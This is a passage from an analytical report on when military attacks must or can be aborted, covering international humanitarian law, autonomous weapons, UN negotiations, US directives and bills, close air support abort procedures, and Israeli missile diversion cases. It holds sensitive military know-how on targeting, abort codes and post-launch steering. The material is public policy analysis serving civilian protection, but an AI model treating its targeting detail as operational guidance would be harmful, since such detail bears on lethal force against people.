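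The ICRC's best argument for a link concerns the choice of weapon. Attackers must take feasible precautions when they choose how to attack, and the limits of the weapon they picked do not excuse an omission. If a missile that can be steered away would have done the same job, the law may require the attacker to use it instead of one that nobody can stop. But military considerations also count, and the steerable missile may be scarce, have a shorter range or need a link that the enemy is jamming. The ICRC itself writes only that the rules "may" require the steerable one.

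### States outside the Protocol

The United States and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I. The ICRC holds that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack still binds them under customary law, and lists it as Rule 19 in its study. Just Security reports that most states and most experts also regard the relevant parts of the Protocol's Article 57 as customary law. The US position on the article as a whole is somewhat unclear, but it differs little from the ICRC's on this duty. The Department of Defense's manual requires feasible precautions and gives as an example cancelling or suspending an attack when new information raises concern about civilian casualties.

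Article 57(2)(b) still differs slightly from the US manual in that it makes cancellation mandatory, while the manual treats it as one precaution among others. A US commander might therefore argue that another precaution, such as using a smaller warhead, was already enough. That argument would be weak if it had become apparent that the harm would be excessive even with the smaller warhead.

### Is steering a missile away a new attack?

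Suppose a crew that can shift cold concludes that the civilian harm will be excessive and knows of a spot where the missile would hurt far fewer people or none. According to Just Security, it is difficult to argue that the crew has no obligation to steer the missile there. But an attack must be directed at a military objective, and an empty field isn't one. If steering the missile there counted as a new attack, the crew would violate that requirement in order to comply with the rule against excessive civilian harm.

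Just Security argues that diverting a missile in flight continues the original attack. The aircraft, the weapon and the people in control are the same, and they are guiding the weapon away from a place. Treating the diversion as a new attack would have a perverse result. Suppose a bus stops at the yard and 20 people get off, while the only open ground within the missile's reach is a field with two farmers in it. If steering towards the farmers were a new attack on civilians, it would be a war crime, and the crew would have a legal incentive to let the missile kill the 20.

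This answer has a serious difficulty. Proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage, and a missile that has turned away from the launcher no longer offers any advantage. Taken literally, the rule then makes any harm to the farmers excessive. The farmers were also nowhere near a military objective, and whoever approved the strike never considered the risk to them.

If continuing to the yard and steering to the field both fail the comparison, only Article 57's duty to minimise civilian harm still distinguishes them, and it favours the field. That reasoning is persuasive if there are 20 people in the yard and two in the field. It is much less persuasive if there are 15 in the field, or if the crew has clear information about the yard and none about the field.

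People may also be hurt at a spot that the crew believed to be empty. The duty to take precautions governs conduct, not results, so the injury alone doesn't prove a violation. The crew would have to show that they chose reasonably in the seconds available, perhaps by using a spot that planners had already checked.

The analysis is harder when friendly forces are at risk. Suppose the people in the yard turn out to be five of the attacker's own soldiers, and steering the missile away would probably kill the two farmers. Just Security proposes treating the soldiers' survival as the new military advantage and the harm to the farmers as the new civilian harm, then applying the usual comparison. The test is whether the attacker's choice was reasonable. Just Security rejects a simple count of lives because armies have always placed a high value on avoiding their own losses.

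States already consider the risk to their own forces when deciding what is feasible, so the proposal has some basis in practice. Its weakness is that it lets an attacker shift the danger created by his own mistake onto people who had no part in it, and the attacker also makes the first judgement of what is reasonable. Just Security concedes that combatants may not wage risk-free warfare at civilians' expense, and calls its own standard equivocal.

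### When nobody is watching

Article 57(2)(b) is hardest to apply to an autonomous weapon without a supervisor, because there may be nobody to whom anything can become apparent. The ICRC considers each engagement an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. The law requires humans to assess attacks, but after activation the weapon selects and engages targets without them. In the ICRC's view, the user must therefore make sure beforehand that every possible strike will be lawful throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes.

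Nobody could do this for a weapon roaming a city for a day. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to limit the duration, area and scale of each operation, keep these weapons away from civilians, and confine them to targets that are military by nature, such as warships and radars. The treaty would also ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. A person can surrender or be wounded within seconds, and a weapon that matches sensor readings against a general profile may not detect either change.

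Theduty to cancel or suspend an attack depends on when the attack legally begins. Suppose a loitering munition circles for two hours looking for radars, and after one hour the commander learns that refugees are entering the area. In the ICRC's view, the attack began when the weapon was activated, so she must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend it. Some lawyers hold instead that such a weapon attacks only when it releases force against a selected target. On their view, there is no attack to cancel until then, when there may be no time left to act. The duty of constant care would still apply, since it covers all military operations, but it is vaguer. Sari notes that the question is unsettled, though the ICRC's view is safer for the refugees.

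Sari disagrees with the ICRC about verification. He argues that the duty to verify concerns the particular object the weapon will hit. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object the sensor has detected is a launcher and not a lorry. He divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the object in law, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that fits the classification.

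He illustrates the division with the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that searches for radar emissions. Before launch, people classify hostile radars as lawful targets and load their signatures into the weapon. The Harpy then detects an emission, compares it with the stored signatures and selects a particular radar. At activation, nobody can finish verifying the target because the weapon has not yet selected one. Nor can anyone finish judging proportionality, since the expected harm depends on who is near the radar that the weapon eventually finds.

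It follows, in Sari's view, that some legal duties remain open after activation, and he sees three ways to meet them:

- The weapon can send what it senses to a person, who makes the remaining judgements. This slows the attack and requires a working link.
- The weapon can make the judgements itself. Sari accepts that current software cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage as the law requires.
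- Designers can program the weapon to disengage whenever it detects a risk to civilians, so that no such weighing is necessary. This demands less of the technology but rules out many attacks, and avoiding all harm to civilian buildings and vehicles is harder than avoiding people.

The option of disengaging is the machine veto discussed earlier, now serving as a way to comply with the law.

Sari concludes that the law does not reserve these tasks for human beings. If people had to make every legal determination before activation, he argues, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, which even the ICRC does not claim. But he holds that when a person can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires that the person do so, unless the drawbacks of the delay would far outweigh the benefit of the extra check.

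The ICRC has a good reply to Sari's objection. If a user activates a weapon in a stretch of sea where only enemy warships match its target profile, she has in effect checked every object it can strike. The weapon's final matching is then a technical task, which the ICRC allows machines to perform. Sari's objection is stronger in areas less clear of other objects. There the ICRC would forbid the weapon, while Sari would permit it if the machine performed well enough.

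Neither position fully covers a change that nobody foresaw. The user's advance assessment need only cover reasonably foreseeable changes, and a program responds only to what its sensors register. According to the manufacturer, the Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting. A school bus that parks beside the radar does not affect the signal, so the weapon does not detect the bus and the harm does not become apparent to anyone.

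This is the best argument for the ICRC's further demand that designers allow a person to monitor an autonomous weapon, intervene and deactivate it in time. If a weapon does not allow this, the ICRC wants it to have an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates the weapon when it no longer serves its purpose. That would stop the weapon from searching for targets indefinitely, but it would not protect the children on the bus if the weapon found its target radar in the first ten minutes.

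Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), an article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, that autonomous weapons can be lawful. They distinguish a weapon that is unlawful in itself from one that people can use unlawfully. An autonomous weapon that can tell a tank from its surroundings might be lawful to use in a remote desert but not in a town. Its users must still follow the rules on precautions, and they could set very cautious limits on civilian harm in advance. Schmitt and Thurnher concluded that existing law would severely restrict these weapons and that there was no good basis for a ban.

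A limit set in advance can also go out of date. As the ICRC notes, the advantage of destroying identical objects changes with the wider military situation. A commander might accept a risk to two civilians for each tank while an enemy column is advancing on a city. If the column surrenders that afternoon, no advantage remains to justify any risk, but the weapon will keep applying the old limit unless someone can reach it. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti go further and argue that the law requires attackers to exercise a discretion that automated systems do not have. Users could avoid an outdated limit by setting it at zero, but they would then be relying on the weapon to detect every civilian.

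### What the UN negotiations have settled

States have discussed whether to write more specific rules on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under the Group of Governmental Experts' draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), states "should" ensure that people can deactivate such a weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

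The wording leaves much open. "Should" is weaker than the "shall" used elsewhere in the draft, for instance in the provision against states manufacturing weapons they cannot use lawfully. Because of "and/or", a weapon with a self-destruct timer and no link to its operator could satisfy the provision. The draft also does not define "timely". Deactivation within ten minutes might be timely for a munition that circles for two hours, but too slow once it has begun its dive.

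The negotiators also narrowed the range of weapons covered. According to Sari, the draft of June 2026 excludes a system if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. A fire-and-forget missile aimed at a chosen target would therefore fall outside the rules, even though nobody can stop it after launch. The draft also calls for human judgement and control, but adds that this does not imply constant direct human control. Several governments had objected that an earlier version of this requirement was too vague and had no clear basis in existing law.

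The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory committee. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) described the outcome as agreement on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. EJIL: Talk!'s legal commentary *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

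The doubt was justified about human control. In another session transcribed by the United Nations, Türkiye stated for the record that the report's references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing law. It added that nobody should read them as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A government that takes this view can accept the report without accepting any new duty to keep an operator able to abort.

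Supporters of a treaty saw the report as a starting point. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the report did not reflect all the progress made in the talks but found it a sufficient basis for negotiations. In a working paper for the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) had urged states to keep the elements already in the draft and add its proposed ban on weapons that target people.

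The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but did not succeed. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding.

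States have not settled whether they will have to make autonomous weapons stoppable, or whether a timer would be enough. The convention's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a stricter rule on either point.

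## What military doctrine and policy require

While states argue over a treaty, armed forces already work under their own abort rules, set out in manuals, standing orders and policy directives. A commander can enforce these rules during combat, and a defence ministry can change them without any other country's agreement. The United States publishes more of its rules than most countries do.

### Positive identification

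Outside self-defence, US forces generally need positive identification (PID) before they attack. The rules of engagement card that US land forces carried into Iraq in 2003 defined PID as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". A soldier who lacked PID had to ask the next higher commander for a decision. In 2009, a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction on no-strike lists and collateral damage made the definition more exact by requiring reasonable certainty about a particular object, defined by its function and location. Knowing that a rocket launcher is somewhere in a village is not enough under this definition.

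"Reasonable certainty" is not defined as a percentage. On a plain reading, it requires more than Norway's test but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Two competent officers could disagree about whether the crew in the earlier example still had reasonable certainty at 86%, after the analyst's first warning.

The 2003 card gave the duty of positive identification (PID) to the person about to fire, but in an air strike several people share it. A drone crew may have followed the target, a ground commander may have vouched for it, and the pilot who releases the bomb may see only a roof at the right coordinates. Unless the mission orders name the person who must hold PID, each of them can assume that someone else does.

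Some misidentifications begin long before the strike, when analysts first select and describe a target. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes a 230-page Pentagon manual on this work, which warns that carelessness can in extreme cases have "negative strategic repercussions". If the target file is wrong, a crew that checks the coordinates against it will not catch the error.

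The definition of positive identification (PID) sets no time limit, so the need to renew it comes from procedure. One such renewal is the final confirmation at the start of the Air Force's engage step. Under the joint targeting manual, staff should also track a target continuously, and if they lose it they will probably have to establish its position and identity again. A crew that watches a lorry disappear under a bridge cannot assume that the next lorry to come out is the same one. If the crew loses PID before weapon release, it has to hold fire until somebody regains it.

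Doctrine gives less guidance on what happens after release, because the published definitions make PID a condition for attacking but do not require it to last until impact. The Department of Defense's law of war manual, as revised in July 2023, partly fills this gap by requiring commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. If the crew learns during the weapon's flight that the identification was based on a mistake, the available information no longer indicates a military objective and the presumption applies again. The crew then has a legal duty to cancel the attack if the weapon still allows it.

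Positive identification (PID) also concerns only the target. The crew can be certain they have identified the launcher correctly while a man wheels his bicycle up to it, so the rules need a separate way to account for bystanders.

### No-strike lists and collateral damage estimates

A no-strike list records places that the law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, mosques and embassies. The 2009 instruction combined these lists with a method for estimating harm to civilians, built on five questions that planners ask in order:

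1. Can we positively identify the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could another weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians are likely to be killed or injured?
5. Is that number excessive, or high enough that a more senior commander must decide?

A collateral damage estimate holds only for the plan that produced it, including the weapon, fuze and aim point. When planners have to count likely casualties, the estimate also assumes a time of day, because they use different population figures for day and night. Each assumption can become an abort criterion. Suppose a local commander may approve strikes that put up to five civilians at risk, and planners expect two in the building at the planned strike time of 2 a.m. but 12 once the workshop downstairs opens at 7 a.m. If the aircraft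 arrives three hours late, the crew can still attack at 5 a.m. If it arrives six hours late, the approval no longer covers the strike, and the crew must abort or request new approval.

According to the instruction, the collateral damage estimate leaves out unknown people and vehicles in transit whose presence intelligence cannot predict, such as pedestrians in a street or cars on a road. The man with the bicycle is in this category. A strike can have the lowest collateral damage rating and still kill him, so a low estimate is no reason for the crew to stop watching.

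A no-strike list protects only the places that somebody has entered in it. If a resident tells a patrol that a building is a clinic, the message has to reach whoever keeps the list. If the aircraft is already on its way, the message also has to reach the crew directly, because updating the list at headquarters will not change the crew's copy. A useful criterion would require the crew to ask for changes to the list shortly before weapon release.

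### Who may call an abort in close air support

Close air support is an attack by aircraft on enemies near friendly troops. A joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), usually on the ground with those troops, directs the aircraft on behalf of the ground commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual *Close Air Support* (2014) describes three types of control. In Type 1, the controller can see both the aircraft and the target and clears each attack separately. In Type 2, the controller also clears each attack separately but cannot see the aircraft, the target, or both. In Type 3, the controller gives one clearance for several attacks within stated limits, such as an area, a period or a kind of target.

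The controller keeps the authority to abort in all three types of terminal attack control, but the types differ in what the crew may do if the radio fails. In Types 1 and 2, the crew may not release a weapon if the radio fails before the controller has said "cleared hot", whereas after a Type 3 clearance the crew may continue attacking without contact. Type 3 therefore resembles an operator-supervised autonomous weapon with a pilot in place of the software, although a pilot can at least notice a crowd that the clearance didn't mention.

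A controller must call an abort if the aircraft is lined up on the wrong target, if friendly troops appear to be in danger, or if the aircrew's safety requires it. These three grounds mostly protect the controller's own side. The duty to stop for civilians comes from the law of war and the rules of engagement. The aircrew can also break off on their own judgement. A scout or drone analyst who sees a civilian normally tells the controller, who tells the aircraft. This extra step adds to the reporting delay, but it leaves the decision to someone who knows where the friendly troops are.

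The abort call is the aircraft's call sign and the word "abort" said three times. US doctrine also guards against forged aborts. When the aircraft checks in, the flight leader can read out a pair of letters from a shared authentication table. The controller looks up the matching reply, writes it down and keeps it secret until he needs it as the abort code, so an enemy listening in hears the challenge but not the reply. Because the controller has already looked up the code, the check takes almost no time during the attack. If they have not agreed on a code, he calls the abort in plain language and accepts the risk that an enemy could do the same.

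ABORT applies only before weapons release. A controller who wants to divert a laser-guided bomb after release has to give a different instruction to whoever is aiming the laser. That person may be in another aircraft, so somebody must establish before the attack who will aim the laser and where the bomb could go instead.

### Cease engagement, cease fire and hold fire

For the three air-defence orders introduced earlier, US joint doctrine also sets out when crews should use each one.

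| Order | Further shots at the target | Missiles in flight | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEASE ENGAGEMENT | Stop | Continue to intercept | Turning a battery to another target |
| CEASE FIRE | Stop, but keep tracking | Continue to intercept | Letting a friendly fighter take over |
| HOLD FIRE | Stop | Destroy | Emergency, such as a friendly aircraft in danger |

The wording can mislead people under stress, because in ordinary speech "cease fire" sounds like the strongest of the three orders. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea. HOLD FIRE is the right order when a missile is already flying at a friendly aircraft, but it only helps if the missile can receive a destruct command or depends on guidance the battery can withdraw.

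The term "weapons hold" is also easily confused with HOLD FIRE, but it is a standing restriction and not an emergency order. Under weapons hold, crews fire only in self-defence or when ordered. Under weapons tight, they may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile. Under weapons free, they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. The status affects how many emergencies arise. A friendly pilot whose identification transponder has failed is fairly safe under weapons tight, since a missing signal does not prove that he is hostile. Under weapons free, the same failure may be enough for a crew to fire at him unless somebody calls HOLD FIRE in time.

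In field artillery, anyone who sees something unsafe at a gun line may call "check firing", and the crews stop at once. This works because a needless pause in a bombardment usually does little harm. An air-defence battery facing an incoming missile has little time for needless pauses, which is a good reason to let fewer people order one.

### What the US directive requires of the weapon

Unlike the orders described so far, which apply to people, the termination clause of the US directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* applies to the weapon, which must stop or request operator input if it cannot finish an engagement as intended. The 2012 version set only one limit on the engagement, "a timeframe consistent with commander and operator intentions". The 2023 version added "geographic area" and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints".

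Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search a square of ten kilometres by ten for two hours. Both versions require it to stop or request operator input when the two hours run out. But if a navigation error takes it three kilometres outside the square after 40 minutes, only the 2023 clause clearly requires it to break off.

Neither version deals directly with new facts about the target. If a school bus parks beside the target radar, as in the Harpy example, the munition can still complete the engagement on time and in the right place. One could fairly argue that the strike would not be "consistent with commander and operator intentions", because no commander intended to hit a bus. But a weapon can follow an intention only if somebody has turned it into a condition that its sensors can check. Planners can add such conditions under the phrase about other constraints, and the clause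 then enforces them, but it sets no abort criteria of its own.

Two other provisions are more relevant. Before development of a new autonomous weapon begins, senior officials must verify that its design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets", but they do this years before anyone knows where the bus will be. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 version incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems "that demonstrate unintended behavior". This does not cover a munition that dives on the radar beside the bus, because the munition is behaving as its designers intended.

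A target group that scatters after launch raises a related difficulty. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The drones were semi-autonomous at launch because a "particular formation" counts as a specific target group. It is unclear whether they may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, the software has taken over part of the selection that the operator was supposed to make. The time and area limits do not resolve this, because the drones can still be within both. A planner could, for example, require the drones to request approval again unless they find at least six tanks within 500 metres of one another.

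The 2023 revision also removed a rule on lost links. In 2012 the department required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed not to select and engage new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 version instead requires that these weapons have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. The result is usually the same, because a drone designed to pick its own targets after losing its link would have an autonomous mode and need senior approval. But engineers now have to infer how a weapon should handle a lost link, which the 2012 rule stated explicitly.

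Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the new version "revises, but does not radically change" the old policy, and called it an inadequate response to the risks. This is right about abort authority, since neither version requires that a person be able to stop every autonomous weapon after activation. Operator-supervised weapons have this ability by definition, but senior officials can still approve a weapon without it. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" for all autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control, and that the appropriate level can vary even between functions of the same weapon. A commander could meet this standard before launch and have no means of intervening afterwards.

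The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield, but the department adds that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets. Officials accept some risk of a wrong strike for the sake of the mission, as the formula for the decision threshold would suggest, but the directive gives no ratio of harm to value. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review altogether, including the officials' check that the design meets the termination clause, though the clause itself remains department policy.

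### The 2026 review

The latest pressure to change the directive comes from the White House's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of war (the defense secretary) until 3 September to issue the update. The stated aim is to speed up the military's adoption of AI while respecting the chain of command. The memorandum attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

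The White House memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor how a system works and what results it produces, and take corrective action. This definition is broad enough to include stopping an attack in flight, and agencies must prioritise research on controllability. The memorandum also forbids any arrangement that would let a commercial company disable a system that US forces depend on, or prevent its use, so a supplier could not keep an off switch for its own software. The ban has a sound military purpose, because it prevents a contractor from ending an air defence engagement remotely, but it concentrates the power to stop a weapon in the chain of command.

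The outcome of the review is not public. On 13 August 2026, three weeks before the deadline, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version. The department must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change and explain its reasons, but it does not have to publish the explanation. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the new policy may never appear in an unclassified directive.

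If the department revises the termination clause, the most useful change would be a small one, such as requiring a weapon to stop or request instructions when it receives or detects information that the commander specified in advance as a reason to abort. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes an official who expected AI to play a growing role in a range of weapons. Software that recognises more of what its sensors detect would make more abort criteria workable.

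### The Senate's provisions

Congress may set its own standard. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. The framework would keep the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

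The bill's more concrete provisions, which matter more for aborts, would require systems to let human operators supervise them, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. Controllers would receive adequate monitoring data, and the system would record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also write the existing review process into law and set testing criteria, even as the administration sought to cut the Pentagon test office's budget by two-thirds.

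This goes beyond the directive, which allows a commander to use an approved autonomous weapon that nobody can stop. But a method of termination may not work in time. A button that takes effect after 20 seconds would satisfy the wording even for a weapon that flies for only 15 seconds. "Ultimate human responsibility" is an even weaker requirement, since a court martial can hold an officer responsible for a strike that she had no means of stopping.

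The committee also wants a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could in time improve the evidence. Near-miss reports would include some of the successful aborts that never lead to an inquiry. If crews reported every late abort and its timing, planners could use measured delays instead of invented ones.

Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, sponsored the amendment on ultimate human responsibility. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that it would effectively override the president's memorandum by keeping people in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. That overstates the conflict, because the memorandum orders faster adoption and an updated directive but does not order the removal of people. A statute would still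 limit any later revision of the directive. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, and Kelly voted against it because of its $1.15 trillion cost and the war with Iran.

The House Armed Services Committee's version would extend limits on autonomous weapons to the use of AI in planning missions and selecting targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would require some kind of governance for the decision-support systems the Pentagon had been using to plan strikes in Iran. The directive does not cover such systems if they are not part of a weapon, but a target list that software compiled from old data can lead to a strike on the wrong target, just as a faulty seeker can.

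None of this was law by 22 October 2026, when the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong safeguards in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Both chambers have to agree on one text, and they could change or drop the provisions on termination before they do.

### Britain, NATO and China

Other governments have chosen similarly flexible standards. Britain's policy on military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, asks for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The British defence ministry's wider framework promises "meaningful human control", which it says it will achieve through "context-appropriate human involvement". "Meaningful human control" sounds stricter than the American wording, but the ministry's explanation makes the two standards nearly the same.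 In some contexts, appropriate involvement could mean a careful decision before launch and no human involvement afterwards.

NATO's principles for the use of AI call for appropriate levels of judgement and care and for clear human responsibility. A separate principle, governability, covers the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The American principles have the same trigger, and neither set covers a case in which the target changes but the system behaves as intended.

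In papers for the UN talks since 2018, China has listed five features that define the autonomous weapons it thinks states should ban. One is that nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started. The others are lethality, the absence of human control throughout the task, indiscriminate effects, and an ability to learn beyond what people expect. A weapon apparently has to have all five features to fall under the ban, which weakens the definition's support for abort authority. A manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding an off switch, however slow, or by leaving out the ability to learn. The papers are also a negotiating position, and they do not establish what Chinese commanders must do when the facts change during an attack.

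### Faster attacks and human approval

The choice between these rules is part of a larger dispute over speed. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg set out the Pentagon's plan to use AI to speed up decisions and link sensors to weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The plan secures funding for the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that every US regional command already uses.

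There are serious arguments for speed, including some that concern civilians. The White House argues that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to them, and a faster attack also leaves less time for information to go stale. At the rate in the lost-link example, the chance that the target is wrong is 22% if a staff needs 20 minutes to strike after its last look, and 7% if it needs five. Software could also speed up aborts. In the 30-second flight, cutting reporting and decision time from five seconds to one would move the latest abort time from second 15 to second 19.

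Sceptics doubt that a person who approves targets at machine speed controls anything. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure manual control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing followed months of argument about AI targeting in the Iran war, including the strike on a school at Minab.

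Simple arithmetic supports the witnesses. Suppose an officer has to approve 60 targets an hour, and checking whether the information about one target is still current takes three minutes. She can check only 20 of them, so her approval of the other 40 adds little to the software's proposal. Approval also comes before release and does not assign anyone to watch afterwards. An officer who has moved on to the next target is poorly placed to abort the attack on the previous one.

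Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that the question was how fast to "run with scissors", and that the present approach was to sprint. CNN also reported that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where they may use AI in the kill chain. The duty to cancel an attack still applies, whatever software proposed the target. But it depends on somebody noticing the harm, which is less likely when the process leaves no time to look.

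The two sides disagree partly about what commanders will do with the time that software saves. If an attack that used to take 20 minutes takes five, a commander could use two of the saved minutes to recheck the target and still strike 13 minutes sooner, or she could use all 15 to attack more targets. Neither the president's memorandum nor the 2023 directive sets a minimum time for checking a target, so in a busy war her choice is likely to depend on how many targets her superiors expect her to hit.

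## What fielded weapons allow after launch

A second look at the target after release can be useless if nobody can change the weapon's course. Weapons in service range from missiles that a crew steers until the last seconds to shells that no one can influence once fired. The official classes are a poor guide to where a weapon falls in this range, since a semi-autonomous weapon can be at either end. How the weapon finds its target and who can still send it a signal matter more than its class.

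### Weapons that a crew steers to impact

A laser-guided weapon flies towards a spot of laser light that an operator keeps on the target. A seeker in the weapon's nose detects the reflected light. The operator can divert the weapon by moving the spot to a harmless place, which is called shifting cold. The spot has to move smoothly, because if the seeker loses it, the weapon can no longer follow it.

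The laser that guides the weapon may be on the aircraft that fired, on a second aircraft or with soldiers on the ground. Most discussion of diverting weapons after launch concerns the Hellfire, a missile that Predator and Reaper drones carry, but according to Just Security, crews can also divert laser-guided bombs and some rockets. Flights last from under 30 seconds to over a minute, depending on the weapon, release height and distance.

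A large bomb is harder to divert than a small missile because it turns less sharply and its wider blast means it must land farther away. Suppose a missile must move 100 metres and can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, while a bomb must move 400 metres and can accelerate at half that rate. The missile needs about three seconds and the bomb about nine. If the flight lasts 30 seconds and the other steps take nine, as in the earlier timeline, the missile can be aborted until second 18 and the bomb until second 12.

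Crews from the United States and its partners have used shift cold in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, though the detailed instructions are usually classified. It is a type of what is officially called "post-launch abort". The Joint Chiefs' manual on close air support, as Just Security quotes it, calls post-launch abort "a procedure of last resort" and warns against offering it to decision-makers as a way to reduce collateral damage. The warning is sound because a commander who expects the crew to divert the missile if anyone appears may approve a strike near a busy road, and the crew then depends on clear video, a nearby empty spot and enough time to steer the missile there.

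### What Israel's videos and inquiries show

A video from the 2014 war in Gaza shows one such diversion. *Israeli Missile Diverted Seconds to Impact*, an account of the footage by the American news site TheBlaze, begins with the launch, 30 seconds before impact. With 20 seconds left, a soldier warned that the man they were tracking might have gone back inside and that they might have to abort. Another soldier could no longer see him. They agreed to wait until the last second and then detonate the missile in an open area. A third speaker warned that people were in the open area. The crew diverted the missile, which exploded on open ground seconds later.

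The crew first considered aborting because they had lost their target, although TheBlaze presents the abort as a diversion to spare civilians. The civilians seem to have appeared where the crew meant to send the missile, which left only seconds to find another spot. Waiting had given the crew a chance to see the man again, but it used up time they turned out to need. The account shows that a crew can complete an abort they first discuss 20 seconds before impact. It does not show how late they could have started the abort, because it omits exactly when the missile turned.

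The military's original release is harder to identify. Human Rights Voices' *IDF Redirects Attack to Avoid Civilian Casualties* (2014) is a catalogue entry for an Israel Defense Forces (IDF) video dated 19 July 2014. It may be the same footage, but TheBlaze called the video new about three weeks into a campaign that began on 7 or 8 July, which suggests a later date.

A more recent case shows that a diverted weapon can create a new danger. On 6 September 2026 the IDF launched a munition at a Hamas fighter in Gaza, and a group of people then approached him. The military's statement, reproduced in Ynet News' *IDF releases footage*, said the operators diverted the munition because it could not be cancelled after launch. It hit a nearby building. Israel National News' *Moments before striking terrorist* (2026) reports that it is not known whether civilians were inside. The group near the fighter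 escaped the strike, but nobody can tell whether the diversion reduced the harm without knowing who was in the building.

The IDF's *MAG Corps Press Release (Update 5 August 2016)* (2016) sets out the findings of the Military Advocate General (MAG), the military's chief legal officer, on a strike near a school in Rafah on 3 August 2014. The IDF fired a precision munition at three men on a motorbike after surveying the routes they seemed likely to take. Seconds before impact, the motorbike entered a roundabout with several exits and left on the road that ran past the school, where displaced families were sheltering. According to the findings, it was by then too late to divert the munition, and the operators could not make out the civilians standing outside. Reports put the number of dead between seven and fifteen, including the three men.

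In Rafah, the attack became wrong because the target moved towards civilians, not because civilians entered the target area. A crew following a vehicle has to keep looking ahead for places where an impact would be unacceptable, which can be impossible if the vehicle reaches a junction just before impact. The IDF had marked the school as a sensitive site and a shelter, but somebody had to connect that information with the motorbike's route in time to stop the attack.

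These cases cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because the IDF chooses which diversions to publish. If it released five videos, the public record would look the same whether it had diverted 20 missiles in 100 attempts or 95. Some of the published successes also did not involve diverting a missile. The Israeli government's *Israel minimizes civilian casualties* shows air strikes that crews called off before carrying them out, which does not require a weapon that can be steered after launch.

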